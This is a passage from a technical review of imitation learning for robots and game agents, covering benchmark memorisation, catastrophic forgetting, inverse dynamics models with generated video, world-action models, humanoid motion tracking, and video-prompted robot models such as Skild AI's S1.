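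When a test uses the same tasks and almost the same layouts as the demonstrations, a policy could get a fairly high score by recognising the task and repeating the usual movements, while making little use of the objects' positions. Zhao and colleagues completed most LIBERO tasks by replaying recorded actions, without using any images.

Two simple changes can reveal a policy that has memorised a movement. If someone moves a bowl ten centimetres to the left, the policy will reach for the old position. If the scene stays the same but the instruction names a different object, a policy that ignores the words will still pick up the usual one. The first failure comes from unfamiliar surroundings and the second from missing intent. An average success rate over many kinds of change would hide this difference. A policy can pass or fail the various changes in LIBERO-Plus for different reasons.

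The TRI team reduced the second problem by designing many of its simulated scenes so that several tasks start from similar arrangements. A policy can't tell from the image which task to do, so it has to use the instruction. Without fine-tuning, the LBM did not always do so. Many simulated demonstrations began with a pause before the robot moved, and policies trained on them sometimes had trouble starting. Removing the pauses helped the single-task policies but made the pretrained LBM more likely to start a task nobody had asked for. The team believes weak language control is partly why the LBM did not consistently beat single-task policies before fine-tuning.

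A policy fine-tuned on a single task doesn't have to use the instruction to choose a task, because the task is always the same. Its success is therefore not evidence that it follows instructions better. To test that, researchers would have to give it an instruction for another task in the same scene.

Success rates fell on most simulated tasks when the TRI team altered the lighting, textures and cameras. The fine-tuned LBMs were affected too, but less than the single-task policies, so the LBMs' lead grew.

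### Losing earlier abilities

Fine-tuning adjusts a network to reduce its error on new examples. Nothing in this process protects skills that those examples don't use, so the network can lose them. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

In the *Minecraft* project, Baker and colleagues fine-tuned a policy with BC on early-game videos, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and receives rewards. The agent had ten minutes to obtain a diamond pickaxe and earned rewards for the items needed along the way. At first, it mostly practised chopping wood and making planks. Skills it would need only later, such as making a wooden pickaxe, brought no reward yet, and training could overwrite them.

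To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for differing from the pretrained policy, measured by KL divergence. In outline, training then maximized

reward − β · (difference from the pretrained policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With it, the agent obtained a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games and an iron pickaxe in more than 80%. Skilled human players managed these in 12% and 57% of games. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 of the 1.3 million games, and the agent got no further than crafting tables. An agent that learned by reinforcement alone, without any pretraining, earned almost nothing.

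This penalty suits reinforcement learning because it preserves the pretrained policy's skills until the agent discovers what they are good for. It is less obviously suitable when fine-tuning is meant to change what the agent does in a familiar place. If the pretrained agent usually turns right at a crossroads, a strong penalty discourages it from learning to turn left.

Models that start from a network trained on images and text can also lose what that network learned about the world. Kadam and Parsa explain that attaching a new, untrained component to produce actions can cause this loss. One remedy, knowledge insulation, stops the new component's errors from changing the original network, which instead learns from a simplified version of the actions. Another is to keep mixing images and text from the web into the training data, but this had no statistically significant effect on π0.5's overall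 success.

Fine-tuning can even make a policy worse at the task it is training on. In one of the TRI team's simulated tasks, which was to turn a cup upside down, the fine-tuned LBM succeeded in only 33.5% of attempts, considerably less often than both the same model before fine-tuning and the single-task policy. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position. The robot didn't freeze like this when the team changed the lighting and textures, so the model could still turn the cup. It may have learned to stand still in response to some detail of the normal scene.

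Like the Dojo Ramp experiment, the fine-tuning comparisons in robots and games mostly test a policy on its new task, so it is unclear how much of its earlier ability it keeps. Testing each fine-tuned policy on a sample of its old tasks would measure this with little extra work.

Including some of the old recordings in fine-tuning, a natural remedy, can undo the purpose of fine-tuning if the policy has no goal signal. Suppose every new run goes to the left jumppad, but only a quarter of the old runs do. If half the examples at the starting point are new and half are old, a BC policy will go left with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 0.625 instead of 1. To go left every time, it has to forget the other players' choices, at least at that spot. With a goal signal, such as an instruction or a future frame, the policy can keep both behaviours because the old and new examples no longer have the same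 input.

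## Robot experiments with recorded and predicted futures

On a new task, a robot's future frames can come from a recording or from a video model that predicts how the scene will change. UniPi (Yilun Du and colleagues, 2023) used a video model to generate future frames from the current image and a written instruction, and an inverse dynamics model then recovered the actions. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of acting through generated video to early systems including UniPi.

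When such a system fails on a new task, either the generated video is wrong or the IDM infers the wrong actions from a correct video. Zhao and colleagues gave the same IDM recorded and generated frames to distinguish these two failures.

### Actions in camera space

Robot actions usually describe where the hand should go in coordinates fixed to the robot's base or the room. These coordinates differ between set-ups, so a movement to the right in the image may increase x on one robot and decrease y on another. An IDM trained on such actions has to learn each set-up's convention along with the movement, and it cannot infer a new set-up's convention from two images.

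Zhao and colleagues therefore trained their IDM, AoE (Align Once, Evaluate Everywhere), to describe movements as they appear to the camera. For each arm, it outputs twelve numbers. Four give the hand's position in the image at the start and end of the movement, one gives the change in its distance from the camera, six describe its rotation and one sets the gripper.

Geometry turns these numbers into a command. Let z be the hand's starting distance from the camera, Δz the predicted change, and u the number of pixels between the image centre and the hand's end position. The hand should then end up at a sideways distance of

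x = (z + Δz) · u / f

from the camera's axis, where f is the focal length in pixels. The robot's joint sensors supply z, and camera calibration supplies f. If z + Δz is 1 metre, u is 60 and f is 600, the hand should be 10 centimetres to the side.

A version of the IDM that output ordinary 3D positions fitted its training data better, but on unseen tasks it succeeded in 0.0% of attempts, compared with 29.2% for the camera-space version.

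AoE trained on 9,637 hours of images paired with actions, including 5,157 hours from real robots, 3,758 from simulators, and 722 from first-person recordings of people. For the LIBERO tests, Zhao and colleagues removed the test tasks from LIBERO-90, a larger collection of tasks for the same simulated arm, and trained the video models on the rest. They split the 50 tasks of RoboTwin, a benchmark for simulated two-armed robots, in half and used each half once as the unseen tasks.

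AoE did not train on the test tasks either, but it may have trained on other tasks in the same simulators. The list of training data includes neither LIBERO nor RoboTwin, yet the appendix describes selecting tasks from LIBERO-90 before AoE's pretraining.

### Recorded and generated images

The table gives success rates in percent. Cosmos and WAN2.2 are pretrained video models, and each generated one video per attempt.

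| Source of the actions | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | LIBERO mean | RoboTwin easy | RoboTwin hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 80.4 | 88.8 | 62.0 | 57.8 | 72.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| AoE with recorded images | 71.6 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 29.2 | 57.0 | 65.3 | 60.7 |
| AoE with Cosmos images | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| AoE with WAN2.2 images | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

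With recorded images, the IDM kept 79% of action replay's success on LIBERO and 98% on RoboTwin's easy setting, but with generated images it kept almost none. Even when a starting position counted as a success if any of its 50 generated videos led to one, Cosmos reached only 5.9% on LIBERO and WAN2.2 only 4.6%.

Zhao and colleagues located the loss more precisely in a further test on 300 cases, selected so that the gripper was visible and replaying the recorded actions worked. Replay therefore scored 100% by design. Converting the true actions to camera space and back lowered success to 98.0%. Inferring the actions from recorded images lowered it to 93.7%, and compressing those images as a video model does lowered it to 91.3%. Using generated images lowered it to 2.0%. A separate method that measured the gripper's position geometrically, without AoE, scored a similar 3.0% on the generated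 images.

Other IDMs fail in the same way as AoE. On LIBERO-Plus, the version of the benchmark with altered scenes, two IDMs trained on data from the test environments succeeded about 55% of the time with recorded images, but only 1.8% and 0.9% of the time with images from WAN2.2.

The generated videos looked plausible far more often than they led to success. Raters who did not know the videos' source judged 77% of a sample from Cosmos plausible and thought 67.5% showed the task completed, but only 0.5% of the same videos led to success. Typical faults were a flat-looking gripper, fingers in impossible positions, and objects that did not belong in the scene.

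Small errors can cause failure when they change the gripper's position relative to the object. In short recorded clips, shifting the gripper by four pixels relative to the object cut success from 75.5% to 23.0%, although raters found 86% of the clips plausible. An edit of the same size in the background left success at 72.5%. With the camera in the example above, four pixels correspond to about 7 millimetres at a distance of one metre.

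### Long tasks and correction during execution

The IDM kept about half of action replay's success on LIBERO's long tasks, compared with 86% in the other three suites. If a long task were just two short ones in a row, we would expect the IDM to keep 0.86 × 0.86, or 74%. The larger loss suggests that errors from one stage carry over into the next.

The robot can only partly correct such errors during execution, because both images in each pair come from the video, which doesn't change once the robot starts to move. If the robot knocks a bowl aside, the IDM still receives images of the bowl in its original place. The only new information it receives is the robot's pose, from the joint sensors.

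The system can correct errors in the hand's position in the image, but not in its distance from the camera or its rotation. The hand's end position in the image is absolute, so an arm that has drifted sideways still receives a command to go to the place shown in the next frame. The system adds changes in distance and rotation to the current values, so an arm that is a centimetre too close to the camera stays a centimetre too close unless another error happens to cancel it.

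This makes the test harder in one way than the trajectory following of Bignell and colleagues, whose agents received a live image of the game at every step. But it is also easier because each attempt started from exactly the same arrangement as the recording.

### Training video models on the actions they imply

An ordinary video model learns to reproduce the whole picture, of which the gripper is a small part. Zhao and colleagues' vision-to-action (VITA) loss adds a penalty for errors that would change the robot's action. During training, the frozen IDM receives the current image o with either the generated future ô or the recorded future o′. If f is the IDM's output and v is the correct output for the recorded action, the loss is

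‖f(o, ô) − f(o, o′)‖² + ‖f(o, ô) − v‖²,

averaged over the training examples. The training signal passes back through the IDM, but only the video model's weights change.

For a small image error Δ, the first term is approximately ‖JΔ‖², where J measures how strongly the IDM's output responds to each pixel. Suppose an error in the wallpaper shifts the inferred hand position by 0.1 millimetres, and an equally large error at the fingertips shifts it by 10 millimetres. An ordinary image loss penalizes both errors equally, but the VITA term penalizes the fingertip error 10,000 times as much because it squares the shift.

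With this loss, WAN2.2's success on the held-out LIBERO tasks rose from 0.3% to 47.0%, and that of Cosmos from 0.4% to 51.7%. Both figures are for new tasks in a familiar simulator, with one video per attempt. On LIBERO-Plus, where the surroundings change instead, both models reached only about 30%. (Recorded images happen to score 47.0% on LIBERO-Plus, which is a different result.)

AoE was both the teacher and one of the IDMs that turned the finished videos into actions, but VITA also raised WAN2.2's success on LIBERO-Plus with the other two IDMs, from 1.8% to 26.8% with one and from 0.9% to 30.8% with the other. This is evidence against the possibility that the video models learned to make images that only AoE could use.

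Fine-tuning the video model on the target tasks, without changing the IDM, also made its videos usable. With videos from a Cosmos model trained on other tasks in the same simulator, the IDM succeeded 3.6% of the time. Fine-tuning Cosmos on five demonstrations of the target task raised this to 18.2%, ten raised it to 29.6%, and fifty to 54.2%, close to the 57.2% for recorded images in that test.

### Predicting the future only in training

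Generating video is slow because the model takes several passes to turn random noise into a picture. A robot might avoid this delay if learning to predict the future already gave the network what it needs to act.

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a world-action model on this idea. During training, the network predicts both future video and actions, but its action part can't access the future frames. At run time, the network processes the current image once and generates only the actions.

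On RoboTwin, Fast-WAM succeeded 91.8% of the time. A version that generated video and actions together reached 90.6%, and one that generated the video first reached 91.3%. Removing video prediction from training lowered success to 83.8%. Fast-WAM needed 190 milliseconds per decision, less than a quarter of the time earlier video-generating models took. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be useful mainly during training.

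*Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) adds a video predictor to π0.5, a robot model built on images and text, during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The success rate on four real tasks rose from 42.5% to 61.25%. On RoboTwin it was 71.2%, compared with a published score of 58.3% for π0.5, but on LIBERO-Plus the gain was only half a percentage point.

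In both studies, the robots performed tasks they had trained on, though sometimes in altered scenes. A policy could do well in these tests without being able to work out how to do a new task.

### Changed scenes and new tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested both designs on new tasks. The designs had the same video model, data and training, and differed only in whether the action part had access to the future frames. The table gives success rates in percent.

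| Test | Generates the future while acting | Predicts it only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks (LIBERO) | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| Altered scenes (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.7 | 53.8 |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| New tasks, videos without actions | 69.9 | 5.9 |

The designs perform almost equally well on trained tasks, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' results. The gap is largest in the last row, where the video part was trained on videos of the new tasks but the action part was not trained on any actions from them. Only the model that generated the future could make much use of those videos.

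*iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap after training on DROID, a large and varied collection of real-robot demonstrations. On three unseen tasks in simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded 9.2% of the time and an IDM with generated futures 96.7%. On three real tasks, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. Fast-WAM sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, so it failed partly because it did not use the instruction to select the right behaviour.

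The gap was much smaller after training on LIBERO. Across several kinds of altered scenes and tasks, the IDM averaged 51.6% and Fast-WAM 44.5% when their video and action parts were trained together. When the parts were trained one after the other, the IDM averaged 54.4% and Fast-WAM 51.3%. The size of the IDM's advantage therefore depends on the training data and procedure as well as on generating the future.

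### Predictions that the action part does not use

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* that Fast-WAM's network contains information about the future that its action part hardly uses. They first checked how well a simple linear model could recover upcoming changes in the scene from the network's internal vectors. Training on future prediction made these changes easier to recover, especially from the deeper layers.

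The researchers then erased this predictive information from the vectors that Fast-WAM's action part receives. This changed the robot's actions less than drawing new random noise for the same decision did. Fast-WAM generates no future frames at run time, so the finding concerns predictions stored inside the network.

To make the information easier to use, Wang and colleagues added a few layers that pass it from the video part to the action part. The table shows success rates (%) on LIBERO-Plus.

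| | No future prediction in training | Future prediction in training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added layers | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| With the added layers | 56.4 | 72.0 |

Future prediction added 5.2 points without the added layers and 15.6 points with them. Although the best model still generated no future frames, it outperformed a version of Fast-WAM that did. That version scored 59.1% in Wang and colleagues' comparison and 67.7% in Zhou and colleagues'. On new tasks in a harder version of LIBERO, the added layers raised success from 2.3% to only 18.8%.

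The VITA loss also helped Fast-WAM without changing how it generates actions. Its success rate rose from 11.2% to 23.6% on the LIBERO tasks that Zhao and colleagues held out. WAN2.2 with VITA and a separate IDM succeeded twice as often on the same tasks, but that IDM was trained on far more action data.

In *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models*, Jo, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict, from the current image, the internal features that a video model computes when it is also given the future frames. Their robot then acted on the predicted features without generating video. It completed 64% of attempts at ten real tasks, compared with 56% for DreamZero, which generates video. Each made 50 attempts, so the difference is only four successes.

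The design could also learn from videos without actions. On new simulated tasks that combined familiar skills, training on these videos raised average success from 0% to 21.7%. Without the training on future features, the same videos had no effect. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that a robot must model the future at run time therefore seems too general. Their results show that a robot performs much worse when it skips this step in the way Fast-WAM does, but a different way of training can recover some of the loss.

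### A future that never becomes a picture

Much of the benefit of generating a future seems to come before the image is recognizable. Zhou and colleagues took a model trained to generate video and stopped the generation early, keeping the video part's output fixed for the rest of the decision. After a single pass over pure noise, the model outperformed the Fast-WAM design by 8 to 90 percentage points, depending on the test. The remaining nine passes added at most 1.8 points.

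The way these models train offers an explanation. If y is the future video and ε the noise, the model learns to predict ε − y from a mixture of the two. When the input is pure noise, it contains nothing about y, so under squared error the best prediction is

ε − E[y | current image, instruction].

The single pass therefore has to estimate the average of the possible futures. If the instruction makes clear what should happen, that average is a blurred version of the right future, which may be enough to guide the arm. At a crossroads with no instruction, the average would blend both roads.

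Zhou and colleagues built Simple-WAM to use only this pass. It reached 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus and 73.6% on new tasks with videos but no actions, better than the model that generated the whole video. It took 75 milliseconds per decision, compared with 287 for full generation and 62 for the Fast-WAM design. On a real task new to the robot, videos without actions raised its success rate from 2.2% to 87.8%.

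*Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that gained less from the single pass alone. Its success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 53.6% to 58.5%, and reached 76.7% when the researchers also trained the network to represent the changes that the robot's own movements cause. Access to a predicted future and training on what matters for control worked much better together than separately.

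Kapoor and colleagues argue that random noise is a poor choice when the data are varied, because in training it has no connection with the future that followed. During training, their model, iWAM, instead finds the noise from which the video model would generate each recorded future, and the action part learns from a single pass over that noise. At run time, the model draws new noise, which selects one possible future, and again makes a single pass. On simulated DROID tasks, iWAM nearly matched the success of the full IDM with about a sixth of the delay.

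### Inferring actions or supplying the future

If the action part of a policy has had enough suitable training, failures on new tasks usually come from the lack of a usable future for it to follow. Zhao and colleagues' frozen IDM worked with recorded images but failed with generated ones. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, videos of the new tasks raised success from 6.3% to 69.9% without any new action labels.

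A predicted future can be unusable because it shows the wrong events or shows the right events too inaccurately. Inaccuracy seems to have been the main problem for Zhao and colleagues, since most of the Cosmos videos appeared to show the task completed, and VITA made such videos usable without adding data from the test tasks. Zhao and colleagues had also trained their IDM only on real images, so it had not learned to handle faulty predictions. Zhou and colleagues trained their action part with futures at every noise level, which may be why it could work from a rough future and why videos of the new tasks helped so much.

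A policy can fail to infer the right actions even with recorded futures. AoE succeeded 1.7% of the time with recorded images after training on only 500 hours of data, compared with 57.0% after training on almost all the data. Its success also fell to 0.0% on the part of LIBERO-Plus that adds noise to the images.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, isolated the IDM's contribution by adapting only the video model to four new tasks and leaving the IDM unchanged. An IDM that used only the local context of each action succeeded 84.0% of the time when its training data included the results of actions other than the demonstrator's. The same kind of IDM trained only on demonstrations succeeded 21.5% of the time, and an IDM with the full context 47.0%. Jo and colleagues found a more basic limit when a robot that couldn't open cabinets also failed to learn from videos how to put something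 inside one.

Generated futures can also work well on new tasks, as in Kapoor and colleagues' 96.7% result. Their simulated tasks were simple ones, such as putting a can in a mug, and DROID is a broad training dataset. Their action part also used the video model's internal features instead of finished pictures, and the robot generated a new future from a fresh camera image every 16 or 24 steps. Zhao and colleagues generated each video from the initial image and did not update it during execution. Neither study tested these differences separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

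A recording removes the need to predict the future, but Zhao and colleagues' recordings showed the same robot arm that was used in the test, with every object starting where it did in the test. Their experiments therefore don't test whether a recording can guide a robot when the objects have moved.

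## Systems that copy a new demonstration without retraining

A recording can guide an agent whose situation differs from the recorded one if its training included such differences. For *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017), Duan and colleagues trained a network on pairs of demonstrations of the same block-stacking task. The network receives the whole of one demonstration, d, and learns to predict the actions in the other. It therefore estimates

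p(action | current state, d),

and a person can later give it a demonstration of a new stacking task without changing its weights. This training requires many different tasks. If every pair showed the same tower, the network could ignore d, just as the *Bleeding Edge* agents trained on 30 runs of one route could ignore the future frames.

In *Zero-Shot Visual Imitation* (2018), Pathak and colleagues trained a robot without expert demonstrations. The robot explores by itself and learns which actions lead from one image to another. A person then supplies a sequence of images of a new task, without actions, and the robot treats each image as its next goal. The rope robot of 2017 worked similarly. Because different actions can lead to the same image, the newer method's training loss also depends on the predicted action's outcome.

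### Practising with a reference motion

In humanoid motion tracking, a robot must reproduce a recorded human motion while keeping its balance. Software first converts the recording into poses that fit the robot's body. These reference poses don't include motor commands, so behavior cloning has no actions to copy, and the controller must learn which commands to use by trial and error in a physics simulator.

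Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SONIC*, describe a controller that NVIDIA built for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints. Fifty times a second, the controller receives recent readings from the robot's sensors and ten upcoming reference poses, and outputs a target angle for each joint. A reward measures how closely the robot follows the reference. One part of it is

exp(−d² / 0.3²),

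where d is the typical distance in metres between the robot's body parts and their reference positions. This part is 0.89 for an error of 10 centimetres and 0.37 for 30 centimetres.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller to maximize both present and future rewards. A reward one second away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one, so a step that restores balance can be worthwhile even if it briefly departs from the reference pose. The simulator also varies the friction, pushes the robot and adds errors to the reference. A push moves the robot out of place, but the reference continues unchanged. SONIC therefore trains on the mismatch between the robot's own past and the recording's future, which the *Bleeding Edge* agents met only at run time.

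### Results on unseen motions

SONIC trained on 611 hours of motion and was tested on three sets of clips. The first set held out new takes of motion types that were in the training data. The second held out 7,016 clips of 182 types that were absent from training, though these types still belong to broad categories that the training data covered, such as dancing and walking. The third was PHUMA, a public collection that other researchers had converted to robot poses with different software. The table gives success rates in percent.

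| Controller | New takes of known types | New types | PHUMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.2 |
| BeyondMimic | 85.4 | 82.0 | 73.8 |
| Any2Track | 69.4 | 61.6 | 78.5 |

The two baselines were trained on different motion data, so their lower scores don't show that SONIC's training method is better. On a real robot, SONIC completed 123 of 124 motions, attempting each once.

An attempt failed if the height of the robot's root (the base of its body), hands or feet differed from the reference by more than 25 centimetres. Horizontal position didn't count, so a robot that made every movement correctly but gradually veered to one side could still succeed. In a game, the same drift would take a character into the wrong corridor.

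*QTOP* (Peschl, Kianfar and Dijkman, 2026) compares several controllers for the same robot on unseen motions. Those trained with the usual reinforcement learning method drifted in this way. The robot's body parts were on average about 4 centimetres from their reference positions relative to the torso, but the hands and feet were about 42 centimetres off when measured in the room. The controllers received no measurement of the robot's position in the room, so training could not teach them to correct this error.

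*Humanoid-GPT* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 2 billion frames of motion, about twenty times as many as SONIC, although many were sped-up or slowed-down copies. It divided the motions into about 300 groups and trained a separate controller on each by reinforcement learning. A single transformer then learned from all these controllers through DAgger. On unseen motions, success rose from 83.3% for a small model trained on 2 million frames to 92.6% for a large one trained on all 2 billion.

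The test set for those figures has only 140 motions, according to *HumanTracker* (2026) by Liu, Qi and colleagues, some of whom also built Humanoid-GPT. A gain of two percentage points therefore corresponds to about three motions. *HumanTracker* introduces a larger benchmark with four families of motion and tests existing controllers on it without further training. The table gives their success rates in percent.

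| Family of motion | TWIST2 | SONIC | Humanoid-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily activities | 60.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Jumps, kicks and fast dancing | 39.9 | 82.1 | 86.9 |
| Movements from handling objects | 91.3 | 97.6 | 97.2 |
| Kneeling, sitting, rolling and getting up | 0.0 | 20.1 | 32.9 |

The last row shows how much unseen motions can vary in difficulty. Liu and colleagues explain that a robot close to the ground touches it with several body parts at once, which makes control sensitive to the exact contacts and friction. Both training datasets also left out some motions that the robot could not perform on an empty floor, such as sitting on chairs.

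### How far ahead the reference has to reach

The current reference pose alone indicates the desired behaviour to the controller. Humanoid-GPT receives no later poses. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) also trained controllers that receive no later poses. All of these controllers completed 1,024 held-out motions without falling, though the motions came from the same collections as the training motions.

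In one test, removing the reference joint velocities, which give a very short preview of where the pose is going, raised errors by 7% to 15%. Removing the recent history of the robot and the reference had a larger effect, raising errors in the position and orientation of the robot's base by 38% to 50%. History seems to do less harm here than in the copycat policies, perhaps because the controller trains on histories that its own actions produced.

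A longer preview can help. *MoViC* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) increased the number of upcoming poses from one to ten, and success rose from 90% to 95% while the average joint-angle error fell from 0.47 to 0.28 radians (about 27 to 16 degrees). One upcoming pose plus a compressed summary of the next ten reached 99% success. But more poses are not always better. *UniTracker* (2025) compared previews of 1, 5, 10 and 20 poses and found that five gave the best balance between responsiveness and stability.

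When a robot follows a live operator, it has to wait for the poses in its preview. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026) uses ten poses spaced 0.02 seconds apart, which delays the robot by 0.2 seconds. A recording avoids this delay because its later poses are already available. For recorded robot motions, SONIC spaces its ten poses 0.1 seconds apart, so its preview covers about a second.

### More motions or more practice

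A controller can follow many new motions after training on very few. *SONIC-K1* (2026) adapts SONIC to a smaller robot. After training on ten clips, the controller succeeded on 63.6% of the held-out clips, under a stricter success rule that also limits foot position error. Training on 9,991 clips raised success to 93.1% and reduced the average position error from 33.5 to 14.7 millimetres. The ten-clip controller came from an earlier run, so the number of clips may not have been the only difference.

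*Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) compares two versions of SONIC on 8,802 held-out motions. The released version, trained on about 700 hours of data with 21,000 GPU hours, succeeded on 98.4%. A version trained on about 40 hours of data with 1,100 GPU hours succeeded on 90.0%. This comparison can't separate the effect of more varied motions from that of more training.

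Peschl and colleagues varied computing time and data separately. They trained on about 4, 12 and 24 hours of motion and measured the error on unseen motions as training went on. Each doubling of computing time, which mainly adds simulated attempts, reduced the error by an average of 5.6%, and each doubling of the data reduced it by 3.3%. From SONIC's published results, they calculated a gain of 3.1% per doubling of computing time and only 0.5% per doubling of data.

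The same formula gives about 5.6% per doubling of clips for SONIC-K1. More data may therefore help most when a controller starts with very little. But average error can understate the value of rare motions. Adding a few hours of rolling and getting up to the training data would hardly change the average over thousands of walks and gestures, but without those hours the robot might be unable to get up.

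### Practice compared with offline imitation

A policy trained offline on a fixed set of recordings doesn't encounter its own mistakes until it acts. A controller trained in simulation learns from its mistakes from the start, and its training examples change as those mistakes change.

BC also penalizes any difference from the recorded action, even if it doesn't affect the outcome. Reinforcement learning scores what happens after the action, so the controller can learn to recover in ways that no person demonstrated. But it needs a simulator, a reward and a lot of computing. Training SONIC took 128 GPUs for a week.

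Neither Luo and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues report a version of their controller trained only on fixed recordings, so their results don't show how much practice helps. One test would be to record SONIC's undisturbed runs in simulation, including its actions, and train an identical network on them by BC with the same reference poses. If the copy fell over on motions SONIC could follow, the lack of practice would be the likely cause. A second copy could learn from runs in which the simulator pushed the robot. Zhang and colleagues' results with noise during recording suggest this copy might do much better, since its data would include recoveries.

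### One video as a prompt

Some robot manipulation models can now take a video of a new task as input. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model gets the new information from its input while its weights stay fixed. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, points out that this ability doesn't seem to arise by itself in robots. Developers often have to train a model specifically to use an earlier video.

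S1, a model from Skild AI, is the most ambitious example. According to the company's August 2026 blog post *Introducing S1*, the model trains on recordings in which a demonstration is the only description of the task. The demonstration may come from a different room, camera angle or body. Duan and colleagues trained their network in a similar way on a much smaller scale, and in both cases the variety of tasks forces the network to use the demonstration.

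Skild AI shows S1 potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making coffee and assembling a kit, each after a single video. The tasks take up to ten minutes, and the company says none of them was in the training data. It also describes some of the movements, such as digging in soil and flipping a pancake, as new to the model. In the plant task, the robot took its first autonomous action eleven minutes after recording started.

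Skild AI also compared video prompts with written instructions, using the same data and computing time and nearly the same network for both. After training on 100,000 hours of data, the model prompted with video succeeded on 66% of the steps in unseen tasks, and the model given written instructions succeeded on 9%. With further training on the new tasks, the instruction model matched the video model after about 380 demonstrations and reached 86% after 2,000.

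Only the company's own demonstration and figures support these claims. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* notes that Skild AI launched S1 without a technical report and published no trial counts, error bars or outside baseline for the 66%. The company hasn't released the benchmark either, so outsiders can't judge how far the unseen tasks differ from those in training.

The 66% is also a poor guide to how often the robot would complete a whole task. Whenever the robot failed at a step, a person stepped in so that the remaining steps could count. This removes much of the effect of accumulating errors, because the robot starts each new step from a good position. If a task had ten steps and each succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would finish the task without help in 1.6% of attempts (0.66¹⁰). Real steps are not independent, and some tasks may be much easier than others, so a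 measured success rate for whole tasks would be far more informative.

S1 follows its demonstration video less closely than a motion tracker follows reference poses. When a video showed someone watering a plant with a watering can, the robot used a cup because no can was available. In another video, the demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but the robot handled the egg with more control. This flexibility is useful in a kitchen, but in trajectory following, departing from the demonstration would be an error.

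### Other ways to use a new demonstration

Paxton also describes Generalist's GEN-1.5, a model from Rhoda, and Ant Group's LingBot-VA v2, and concludes that these models and S1 prove that the approach scales. That conclusion is too strong for S1, at least until Skild AI publishes more. For GEN-1.5, Paxton cites Generalist's announcement on social media. The Behavior Prompting Policy, a research project in the same overview, takes as input a single recording that a person makes with a handheld copy of the robot's gripper.

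NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* presents PsiBorg, which needs only one image of the goal. It first estimates how long reaching the goal will take, then chooses the next actions. The estimate matters because the same image can require a quick movement if the goal is one second away and a slow one if it is five seconds away. Schäfer and colleagues supplied similar information when they gave their IDM the value of K. The lab says the estimate greatly improves the predicted actions, but its page has only demonstrations and no success rates, and the paper is not out yet.

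Another approach stores the demonstrations and looks them up at run time. Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Behavior Cloning*, search a collection of recordings for stretches that resemble the robot's recent past. They find weights g that combine these stretches into a close match,

Σ gᵢ · (recorded past i) ≈ current past, with Σ gᵢ = 1,

and apply the same weights to the actions that followed. A small correction, also fitted to the recordings, completes the prediction. Fitting the system takes seconds, so adding a demonstration is quick, though it still requires a collection and not just one recording.

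This method has no input that specifies the desired behaviour. If two recordings have the same past but then turn opposite ways, it gives each a weight of ½, because it keeps weights small. It therefore averages the turns, as single-output BC does. Adang and colleagues assume that the recent past identifies the expert's next action, which is false at a crossroads.

### Where the success comes from

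For S1, the comparison between video and written instructions is the best evidence that the future signal matters, because both models had the same data and computing time. This comparison measures how much more a video conveys than words, and the difference is very large if the figures of 66% with video and 9% with written instructions hold up. For the trackers, most of the signal's value comes from the current or next pose. Extending the preview to ten poses added five percentage points in Han and colleagues' test.

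Practice is the most likely reason that a controller trained on ten clips could follow almost two-thirds of the unseen ones. But the reference poses also made its task easier, because they show roughly where every joint should go. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's main controller adds corrections to the reference joint angles, so much of what it has to learn is how to keep its balance. An image from further along a route helps a game character much less, because the character still has to work out which stick movements lead there. Practice might therefore achieve less in the game with the same amount of data.

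Broad data helps partly by teaching a model to use the future signal. After training on only 1,000 hours of data, Skild AI's model with video prompts succeeded on 43% of the steps in familiar tasks, compared with 53% for the model with written instructions. With more data, the model with video prompts did better than the one with written instructions. Skild AI suggests that a model can overfit to a small number of videos, which contain far more detail than a sentence. The benefits of broad data and the future signal therefore can't simply be added together.

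S1 also sometimes tries again after a mistake, even in tasks it hasn't trained on. These recoveries could come from varied training recordings, which Jelley and colleagues suspected was why their pretrained agent turned back to a missed jumppad. They could also come from practice that Skild AI hasn't described, since the company has not yet explained S1's training in detail.

SONIC and Humanoid-GPT failed in at least two-thirds of their attempts at motions close to the ground, even though they had a complete reference to follow, long training in simulation and the largest motion datasets of the controllers tested.
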